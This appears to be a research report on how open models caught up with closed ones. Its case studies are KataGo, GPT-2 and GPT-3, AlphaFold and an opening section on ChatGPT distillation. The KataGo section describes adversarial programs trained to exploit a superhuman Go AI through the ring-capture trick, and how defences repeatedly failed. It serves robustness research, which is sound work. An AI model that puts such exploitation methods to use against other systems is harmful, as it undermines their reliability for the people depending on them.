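| Go-specific inputs | The network receives facts such as which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55 |
| Mixed search lengths | The program searches fully on a quarter of moves and briefly on the rest, so it finishes more games | 1.37 |
| Opponent's reply | The network also predicts the next move by the other side | 1.30 |
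| Forced trials | The search gives unlikely moves a minimum number of tries, then removes the unhelpful ones from the training data | 1.25 |

Together, these multiply to a factor of about 9, well short of the reported 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the gains, since several changes helped more as training went on, and that differences in engineering explain some of the rest. The total gain is therefore better established than its causes. Most of the changes would work in other games, but the Go-specific inputs lose some of the generality that DeepMind had aimed for.

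Volunteers have since taken over KataGo's training. By 2022 the training had used more than 15,000 processor-days, about 30 times as many as the original run, and the network could compete with top professionals without any search.

### Beating a superhuman program

Because KataGo's weights were public, researchers could study its failures, which supporters of open models claim as a benefit for safety research. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wu had also released older versions of the network, so the attacker could train against weak versions before moving on to stronger ones.

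The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers then blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another attacker, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. With 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, KataGo lost 97.3 percent of games. With 10 million, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

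People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. Others have since used the trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. FineArt is a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent, so a weakness found in an open model can also be used against a closed one.

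KataGo's open weights let an outside team search for weaknesses on its own machines. Open weights were not strictly necessary for this kind of attack. Around the same time, another group trained attackers against a proprietary replica of AlphaZero, and the attackers won 65 percent of games when the replica used 800 simulations a move. Public access was also not enough by itself, since players had used KataGo for years without anyone, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, exploiting the flaw.

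### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring pattern. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently, in case the flaw came from KataGo's architecture. The researchers trained new attackers against each.

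| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations won only 4 percent at 4,096, though a different attacker won 42 percent at 65,536. But every defended program was still vulnerable to some version of the ring attack. Another attacker found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 simulations.

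The vision transformer result makes KataGo's architecture an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since a program that plays only opponents as strong as itself may never encounter the strange positions that a weaker but specialized opponent would create. They think training against a much larger collection of attacks might still work, because resisting any one known attack takes little computation. Most of the computation goes into finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much as the defence in their nine rounds.

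## GPT-2 and GPT-3: staged release and the first open language models

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user types, citing danger as its reason. DeepMind had also withheld AlphaGo Zero's weights, but it had not argued that the program was dangerous. Six months after OpenAI's decision, outsiders published a model similar to GPT-2. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed about a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-2, and the first open models of its size appeared two years later.

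### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and could sustain an essay or news story for a page or more. Even on familiar topics, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. The company published a paper and a small version with 124 million weights, and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

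OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-2 announcement that some researchers could reproduce and publish the work. It presented the delay as a way to limit who could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August. Four research institutions agreed to study GPT-2's misuse, detection and biases in the meantime.

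Each stage also helped imitators, because the small versions came with working software. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, concedes that secrecy no longer worked as a defence once the company had described the model and released a smaller one. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model.

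### Two student replications

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two Brown University graduates, published their replication of GPT-2 later that month. They and their colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no earlier experience with language models. They started with the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed it to train the way GPT-2 had. They kept most of Grover's settings.

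The data took more work to reconstruct. OpenAI had said that it used web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points from readers, but it gave few details of how it cleaned them. Gokaslan and Cohen took the links from a public archive of Reddit and discarded videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They also removed pages that weren't in English and pages from Wikipedia, which several language tests draw on. They then compared five-token sequences across documents to find and delete near-duplicates. Finally, they dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be incoherent. A sample of OpenAI's data that later became available included documents as short as 40 tokens, so the two collections were similar but not the same.

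Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google donated the computing time. To judge the result, the team used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word or token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test collections. They tried several times to ask OpenAI how it had run its own tests but got no answer, so the comparison may not be exact.

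Another student's attempt went much worse. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about a week on Google hardware that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His *Addendum* (2019) gives the results of tests that OpenAI helped him with. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, his model had a perplexity of 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. On Wikipedia text it had 44, compared with 19. Leahy doubted that his model wrote as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

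Leahy had the paper and enough computing power, so the difference probably came from the settings and other training details, as Leahy himself thought. Gokaslan and Cohen avoided much of that trouble by using Grover's tested settings. Their claim that an "overwhelming number" of people could replicate GPT-2 was therefore a little too strong, at least for anyone starting from OpenAI's paper alone. Their second argument for publishing was that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by other language models.

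Their dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than their model. In early 2023 it was the most downloaded of 20,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook had also used it to train a language model called RoBERTa.

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

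OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. This was partly because the last increase in size seemed to add little risk. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the model's writing at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI acknowledged that others had published larger language models since August, but it finished its planned schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

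Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could produce white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist propaganda after they fine-tuned it on writing from each ideology. OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums where people had previously organized disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people who understood little about the technology, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. It found no one writing code to misuse the model.

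That is weak evidence about skilled attackers, who don't plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues say they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminal groups. The finding also can't show whether the delay prevented anything. Since August, people who wanted a large model had been able to download the 774-million-parameter version or OpenGPT-2, and there is no way to know what they would have done with the full GPT-2 in February.

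Detecting machine-written text also proved difficult. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but said this was not good enough to rely on alone. It had earlier said a working system would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. OpenAI had built the detector on RoBERTa, a model trained partly on the data that Gokaslan and Cohen had collected to copy GPT-2.

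### GPT-3 and the models that tried to match it

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, and its training took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI offered the model only as a service, without the staged release it had used for GPT-2. It published a detailed paper but no weights, not even for the smaller versions it had also trained.

| Model | Date | Weights | Developer | Who paid for the computing | How close it came to GPT-3 |
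|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | EleutherAI | Google | Better than GPT-2, far below GPT-3 |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | EleutherAI | Google | About level with a GPT-3 version of similar size |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | EleutherAI | CoreWeave, a cloud company | Clearly weaker, with a sixth of the training compute |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Meta | Meta | About 2 percent lower on average over 14 tests |
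| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | BigScience, an international group of researchers | French research agencies | Same size, but weaker |

Leahy went on to help found EleutherAI, which set out in 2020 to replicate GPT-3 with volunteers. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible ending for a short passage, GPT-2 got 51 percent right. Of EleutherAI's early models, the larger GPT-Neo got 56 percent and GPT-J got 66. The GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion weights got 67 percent, and full GPT-3 got 79. EleutherAI and OpenAI ran the test slightly differently, so the one-point gap between GPT-J and the smaller GPT-3 isn't meaningful, but the thirteen-point gap between GPT-J and full GPT-3 is. The volunteers could match OpenAI's results at a given model size, but they couldn't afford to train a model as large as full GPT-3.

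CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its machines for free to train GPT-NeoX-20B, partly to test the hardware for its new cloud business. CoreWeave's budget and a chip shortage limited the model to 20 billion parameters.

Meta and BigScience had enough computing power for full-size models. Meta published OPT-175B's training code and the engineers' project log, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and had relevant publications. BigScience released BLOOM to everyone, under a licence that prohibited some harmful uses. The French agencies CNRS and GENCI gave BigScience computing time worth about €3 million on a public supercomputer.

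Open models took 24 months to match GPT-3's size if one counts OPT, or 26 if one counts only models whose weights anyone could download, such as BLOOM. They probably took longer to match its usefulness, since later experience suggested that both OPT and BLOOM were much worse than GPT-3 at practical tasks. Meta's LLaMA is a better candidate for matching GPT-3's usefulness, since its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta reported in February 2023, 33 months after GPT-3 appeared.

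### What slowed the copies down

The most detailed study of this period is by Ben Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In 2022 he examined nine large language models that followed GPT-3, including OPT, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B. He drew on papers, project logs and conversations with people who had built such models. Many of his figures are personal estimates with wide stated ranges, so they are better for ranking the obstacles to replication than for measuring them.

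He ranks computing power first. Every successful project had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on it, and he estimates that it made up 87 percent of combined spending on computing and salaries, with a plausible range of 64 to 98 percent. He estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT, which was cheaper largely because Meta used newer chips. Trial runs and experiments would have roughly tripled or quadrupled both figures.

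Engineering skill comes second, and Cottier points out that the salary figures understate its importance. A model this large doesn't fit on one processor, so engineers have to divide it among hundreds, keep them all busy, and diagnose failures during training. Only teams of ten or more had managed it, with the possible exception of BLOOM, which drew on many outside contributors. EleutherAI wanted to train a model of this size but lacked the hardware. Sid Black, a leader of its GPT-NeoX project, estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the skill to train a full GPT-3. Cottier thought that was too optimistic, since the team never got far enough to encounter the problems of a run that size.

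Cottier ranks GPT-3's publicity as the factor that most helped others replicate it. The paper showed that a much larger model would be much more capable, an idea few companies had been willing to bet millions on. He guesses that this brought similar work at DeepMind and Google forward by six months, with a range of one to eighteen. The technical details in the paper mattered less. He estimates that knowing OpenAI's training settings saved a replicator about 8 percent of its computing costs. EleutherAI copied those settings because it couldn't afford to search for its own, and saved perhaps two weeks.

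Donated computing time was next. Without it there would have been no GPT-NeoX-20B or BLOOM.

Open training code also helped others replicate these models. In 2019 NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, software for dividing a language model among many processors, and OPT, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B all used it. Gokaslan remarked that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to publish the code, which encourages people to train models on its chips. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had released GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner and Meta only two weeks sooner. Small groups gained more from open code because they had fewer engineers to write their own.

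Data was a smaller obstacle. EleutherAI's volunteers assembled an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile without funding, and Meta later used part of it to train OPT.

Cottier also tried to count how many people had direct access to the weights of a model like GPT-3, rather than access through a company's service. Before OPT, the only way to get such weights was to work for an organization that had trained its own model. He found nine such models, none of them widely available, and the core teams he could count totaled 73 people. He estimated that about 1,000 researchers, with a range of 200 to 3,000, would qualify for OPT's weights in its first year. He concluded that publication had overtaken independent development as the main way such models spread. The comparison is loose because it sets people who were eligible for a copy against people who had built a model, and not everyone eligible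 applied. His conclusion became firmer soon afterward, when BLOOM's weights were released without an application requirement.

### Cottier's forecast

EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all said they were reacting to closed models that outside researchers couldn't study. Cottier predicted in late 2022 that releases like theirs would continue for at least five years. He gave a 70 percent chance that at least one developer willing to publish would stay within a year of the best models, and an 80 percent chance that poorer groups would still want access badly enough to persuade such a developer to provide it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 56 percent.

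Four years later, the forecast has been accurate so far. DeepSeek's R1 followed o1 well within Cottier's one-year limit, and open releases have continued through Kimi K3. K3 can do some of the research involved in training language models. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, AI agents try to speed up the training of a small model like GPT-2. K3 scored 52 percent, close to the 54 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although Claude Fable 5 reached 82 percent.

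The reasons for releasing models have changed more than Cottier expected. He named Meta as a company that might keep supplying open models, and he pictured a rich developer responding to frustrated academics. The strongest open weights now come from Chinese companies that have their own business reasons for releasing them. The forecast has done less well if "reactive" is essential to it than if one only counts releases.

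Cottier also thought it more likely than not that open releases would decline substantially after the five years. The leaders might get too far ahead, or the companies still willing to publish might decide that doing so had become too dangerous. Neither had happened by late 2026, but the five years do not end until late 2027.

### The cost of training GPT-2 again

Hobbyists can now afford to train a model as good as GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has done it repeatedly. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) estimates that the original training run cost $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices at $8 an hour each over seven days. The estimate relies on a 2019 Reddit thread and a model description on Hugging Face, but it is close to the $50,000 that Gokaslan and Cohen gave for their copy.

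| Date | Project | Machine | Hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 devices | 168 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy's llm.c | 8 NVIDIA H100s | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy's nanochat | 8 NVIDIA H100s | 12 | $288 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 8 NVIDIA H100s | 3.04 | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 NVIDIA H100s | 2.02 | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 NVIDIA H100s | 1.65 | $40 |

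The 2024 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the October 2025 one from Willison (2025). The 1.65-hour record listed by RepoPilot still stood in June 2026. At the machine's rate of $24 an hour, that run cost about $40, roughly 1/1,100 of the original cost.

Since every run from 2024 onward used the same type of machine, one can separate cheaper hardware from better methods fairly well. For the years before that, the comparison has to rely on the chips' rated speeds. A TPU v3 device could perform up to 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion in the same kind of arithmetic and cost $3.50 an hour in 2024, so a dollar bought about 5.4 times as much computation. The cost of training fell 64-fold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves a factor of about 12 for everything else:

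2019 to 2024: 5.4 (hardware) × 12 (methods) ≈ 64

2024 to March 2026: 1.2 (lower rent) × 14.5 (methods) ≈ 17

Whole period: about 6 (hardware) × 170 (methods) ≈ 1,100

"Methods" here means anything that gets more learning out of the same machine, including better training text and software that uses the chip more efficiently. Karpathy credits, among other things, a more efficient procedure for updating the weights and a collection of web pages chosen for their educational content. According to nanochat, most of the drop from 2.76 hours in February to 2.02 in March came from switching the dataset to NVIDIA's ClimbMix.

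The factor of 170 probably overstates the improvement from newer methods. The 2024 run trained a model the size of the full GPT-2, whereas nanochat can use a model of any design as long as it beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. Training on text that resembles those tests will raise the score without making the model better at everything GPT-2 could do. The costs also exclude all the experiments that led up to each record.

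The gain is smaller but still large in a stricter contest, where entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on fixed hardware and data until it predicts text to a set standard. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that training time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to 1.43 minutes in 2026, a 31-fold gain. Many of nanochat's improvements came from this contest, although Karpathy found that some of its tricks didn't help his larger model. The latest nanochat records came from autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent tests changes to the training code by itself and keeps the ones that work.

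## AlphaFold and open protein structure prediction

DeepMind built AlphaFold, a series of programs that predict the shapes of proteins. It released the second version's code and weights in 2021 but published the third in 2024 without either. Outsiders rebuilt both versions, and by mid-2026 several open programs beat AlphaFold 3 at one of its hardest tasks. By then another company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, had a stronger program that it kept private.

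### What the programs predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is easy to read. But finding the shape by experiment usually means growing a crystal of the protein and studying how it scatters X-rays, which can take months or years, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence.

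The program first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. When two positions touch in the folded protein, a change at one often comes with a change at the other, so positions that vary together are probably close. The network keeps an estimate for every pair of positions and repeatedly revises it by looking at third positions. This works because distances have to be consistent. For any positions u, v and k:

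distance(u, v) ≤ distance(u, k) + distance(k, v)

If u and v are both close to k, they can't be far from each other. The network then converts its estimates into atomic coordinates and runs again with that first answer as an extra input.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drug molecules and ions. This matters for medicine because most drugs work by attaching to a protein. The model keeps the table of pairs but places the atoms by diffusion, which starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step toward a plausible arrangement. Different random starts give different answers, so users often run the model many times and keep the structure with the highest confidence score.

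### OpenFold and the second version

DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 2 appeared in July 2021 with the weights and the code to run them. On the same day, a University of Washington group published RoseTTAFold, a somewhat less accurate program it had designed after DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at a conference. Both groups at first allowed only non-commercial use of their weights.

Anyone could therefore run AlphaFold 2, but DeepMind had not released the training code or the sequence alignments it had computed for training. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to recreate both. Recomputing the alignments took four million hours of donated computer time. By June 2022, eleven months after DeepMind's paper, OpenFold had trained its own version from scratch and matched the original's accuracy.

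DeepMind had meanwhile opened AlphaFold 2 to commercial users, so OpenFold was no longer needed for commercial use. But it also let researchers study how such a program learns. The OpenFold team found that the model reached 90 percent of its final accuracy in the first 3 percent of training time, and that it could learn a good deal from as few as 1,000 experimental structures. Both findings were encouraging for groups with small budgets.

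### Publishing AlphaFold 3 without code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024. DeepMind offered a website instead of the code and limited each user to ten predictions a day, according to the GGR Newsletter. *Nature*'s policy required authors to make their code promptly available to readers. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported that Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for the journal, had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it.

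Dunbrack and nine other scientists wrote to *Nature* that the AlphaFold 3 paper's level of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May, according to Undark. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist quoted in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, said researchers could not test or reproduce the paper's claims.

OpenAI had cited danger as its reason for withholding GPT-2. With AlphaFold 3, *Nature*'s editor appeared to point to biosecurity, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. But DeepMind's own explanation was mainly commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, said it had to balance access for scientists against the plans of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet.

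Kohli soon promised that academics could download the model within six months, and DeepMind released the code about on time, on 11 November. The licence ruled out commercial use. According to Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024), researchers had to apply for the weights and wait two or three days for approval. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that only those with an academic affiliation qualified at first. Two years later, DeepMind was still the only source of the weights. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which tested AlphaFold 3 on different kinds of computer, published its code and results but had to send readers to DeepMind for the model. AlphaFold 3 is therefore not an open-weight model, although many accounts call it open source.

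### The rebuilds of AlphaFold 3

The ban on commercial use set off a race to build a version that companies could use, according to MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1, open-source model predicting biomolecular structures*. The Apache and MIT licences in the table both allow commercial use.

| Program | First release | Developer | Licence | Compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | Apache 2.0 | Similar on general tests, worse on antibodies |
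| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | Researchers at MIT | MIT | Similar on general tests, worse on antibodies |
| Protenix | January 2025 | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Apache 2.0 | Version 1 ahead, by its developer's own figures |
| OpenFold3 | October 2025 | OpenFold Consortium | Apache 2.0 | Close on most tasks, much worse on antibodies |
| ESMFold2 | May 2026 | Biohub, a non-profit | Free to download | Ahead on antibodies |
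| OpenDDE | July 2026 | Aureka AI | Apache 2.0 | Ahead on antibodies |

The first rebuilds looked like quick successes. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, the developers' own paper, found AlphaFold 3 slightly ahead of Boltz-1 at predicting how proteins fit together, but by less than the margin of error. Chai-1 was close behind. All three programs often produced structures with physically impossible details, such as overlapping atoms. Among top predictions, 43 percent of Boltz-1's passed every physical check, compared with 58 percent of AlphaFold 3's and 27 percent of Chai-1's. A revised version, Boltz-1x, raised Boltz's rate to 97 percent, overtaking AlphaFold 3 on this measure.

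*Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* later compared the three programs on harder problems, complexes involving antibodies and T-cell receptors, which are the proteins the immune system uses to recognize its targets. AlphaFold 3 generally did best on all of them, even though each program had 100 attempts at every complex. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* found that the next Boltz program, Boltz-2, narrowed the gap but remained slightly behind. Boltz-2 could also estimate how tightly a drug molecule binds, which AlphaFold 3 can't do, and this made it more useful to some drug developers despite its lower accuracy.

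The first version of OpenFold3 also trailed AlphaFold 3 most on antibodies, and it did worse on drug molecules in unfamiliar binding sites, according to Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released an improved version with its training data and code, making it one of the most fully open rebuilds. The consortium still listed antibodies as a major priority for the rest of the year.

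### Catching up on antibodies

Antibodies are hard for these programs, which usually rely on aligned sequences to predict which parts of two proteins touch. An antibody and its target seldom share an evolutionary history, so their aligned sequences contain little of this information. The binding loops are also flexible and vary greatly from one antibody to the next.

The usual measure of success is DockQ, which compares a predicted complex with the experimental one:

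DockQ = ⅓ × [F + 1 / (1 + (i/1.5)²) + 1 / (1 + (L/8.5)²)]

F is the share of true contacts that the prediction gets right. The other two terms shrink as errors grow. The error where the molecules meet is i, and the error in the position of the smaller molecule is L, both in ångströms (an atom is a few ångströms across). A prediction with half the contacts right, i = 1.5 and L = 8.5 scores 0.5. Any score above 0.23 counts as acceptable.

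Tamarind Bio, a company that rents out structure prediction programs, reports in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that it ran three new ones on two sets of antibody complexes. The last column of the table comes from the developers of OpenDDE, who used 164 newly published complexes.

| Program | FoldBench | Elofsson/Fromm set | New complexes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% | – |
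| Chai-1 | – | – | 16.7% |
| OpenFold3 | – | – | 21.9% |
| Boltz-1 | – | – | 25.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | – | – | 50.0% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% | – |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% | 51.0% |
| OpenDDE | 76.1% | 64.5% | 66.4% |

FoldBench has 172 antibody interfaces, so leads of 19 points or more are too large to be luck. But Tamarind took AlphaFold 3's score from earlier published work instead of rerunning the program, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap. The second set excludes structures the programs could have seen in training. The leads there are much smaller, and Protenix-v2 scores below AlphaFold 3. It seems safe to say that the best open programs had at least matched AlphaFold 3 on antibodies by mid-2026, and probably passed it.

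The lag therefore depends on the task. Open programs took about four to six months to come close to AlphaFold 3 on ordinary complexes and about two years on antibodies. If ByteDance's claim for Protenix-v1 holds, the antibody lag was somewhat shorter. Protenix's documentation describes it as the first fully open program to beat AlphaFold 3 with the same training data cutoff, model scale and computing budget per prediction.

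None of these programs can reliably pick out a working drug. In *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaFold 3, Protenix-v2, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE on 4,184 pairs of antibodies and targets for which they had experimental evidence of binding. The predictions gave substantial but incomplete information about which antibodies bind. For comparing antibodies against the same target, the best guide was often the program's confidence in the parts of the antibody outside the binding loops. A laboratory still has to make and test the candidates, whether the program is open or closed.

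### Why outsiders could keep up

Most of the necessary data was already public. Biologists have deposited more than 200,000 experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 entirely on public data. The AlphaFold 3 paper described the method in enough detail for the MIT group to start from the same approach and look for improvements.

DeepMind's earlier openness helped too. According to NVIDIA, OpenFold3 was trained on about 13 million structures, most of them predicted using AlphaFold 2's weights. OpenFold3 was therefore partly distilled from AlphaFold 2, which that model's licence allows. But DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 forbid training similar programs on its predictions.

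The computing bill was manageable. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), the OpenDDE paper, reports about 414,000 hours on graphics processors, or 47 years on a single one. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy's GPT-2 runs cost on newer chips, that would be about $1.2 million. If the chips were A100s, each rated at 312 trillion operations a second, the total was at most:

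414,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 operations

Chips rarely run at full speed, so the true figure was probably below GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23. OpenDDE is also large for its kind, with a central component that needs about nine times the computation of AlphaFold 3's.

Drug companies fund OpenFold because they don't want to depend on Google, and in return they get early access to OpenFold's models and a say in its research priorities. The open projects also save one another money. OpenDDE used training data from OpenFold3 and followed methods from Protenix and ESMFold2.

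### What stays closed

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which it describes as more accurate than AlphaFold 3 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds* reports that IsoDDE got 50 percent right on a test of drug molecules in unfamiliar proteins, compared with about 23 percent for AlphaFold 3.

Isomorphic published 27 pages of results for IsoDDE but little about the method. It offers no public access, not even a website like AlphaFold 3's, so outsiders can't check the figures. Walters, a researcher quoted by Patsnap Synapse, points out that Isomorphic doesn't explain in the report how it separated its training data from its test data, and any overlap would inflate the scores. In Scientific American, AlQuraishi nevertheless called IsoDDE a major advance, comparable to a new generation of AlphaFold.

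OpenDDE is the most direct attempt to match IsoDDE. Its abstract, published five months after Isomorphic's announcement, claims the same level of accuracy, but the body of the paper reports a remaining gap on antibodies. Its developers did not optimize the program for drug molecules, the area of IsoDDE's 50 percent result, and they could compare it only with the scores Isomorphic had chosen to publish. So an open program has approached IsoDDE on antibodies, but there is no good evidence that one has done so on drug molecules.

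Isomorphic Labs has money to extend its lead. In November 2026 it announced that it had raised $5 billion, and it still described IsoDDE as proprietary. DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team that summer, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. But DeepMind still publishes some of its work. In October it released the code for AlphaProtein Novo, which designs new enzymes, according to Yeniçağ's *Google'dan devrim niteliğinde yapay zekâ*.

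Some of the people who rebuilt AlphaFold 3 have also become less open. Chai Discovery kept its next model, Chai-2, closed. The creators of Boltz-1 founded a company that sells online access to its newer design tools (Buntz, 2026, *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*).

### How far the case applies to language models

Much as with GPT-3, a developer with a commercial interest kept its model's weights private, and outsiders built open versions with help from companies that stood to gain. In both fields, open models tend to match proprietary models on easy benchmarks well before they do on hard ones.

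The biggest difference is in the data, because language models have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Much of what makes a recent model useful comes from private material, such as examples that a company has paid people to write or generated with its own models. Developers also can't check a language model's advice against a measured structure, so it is harder to tell whether a copy is as good as the original. The cost of language models has also grown much more. A few million dollars still buys a competitive protein program, but even the first training stage of K2-Horizon, which is not a frontier model, took several times as much computation as OpenDDE.

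IsoDDE is the closer parallel to today's closed language models, because outsiders have its scores but almost no description of its method. OpenDDE's developers could still get near some of those scores by combining published methods with a larger model and more computing power. They admit they can't tell which differences from IsoDDE account for the remaining gap.

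## ChatGPT and the models trained on its answers

A chatbot gives imitators far more to work with than IsoDDE did, because every answer is an example of the behaviour they want to reproduce. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Within four months, students had trained small models on text from OpenAI's systems for a few hundred dollars each. They reported that the copies were nearly as good as the originals, though later tests showed that they weren't. The method became more useful as models improved, and in 2026 American companies accused Chinese ones of using it on tens of millions of exchanges.

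### The LLaMA leak

In addition to the answers, the students needed a base model, which is a model trained on ordinary text but not yet trained to follow instructions. They used Meta's LLaMA, announced in February 2023, which came in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta gave access only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link on the web forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

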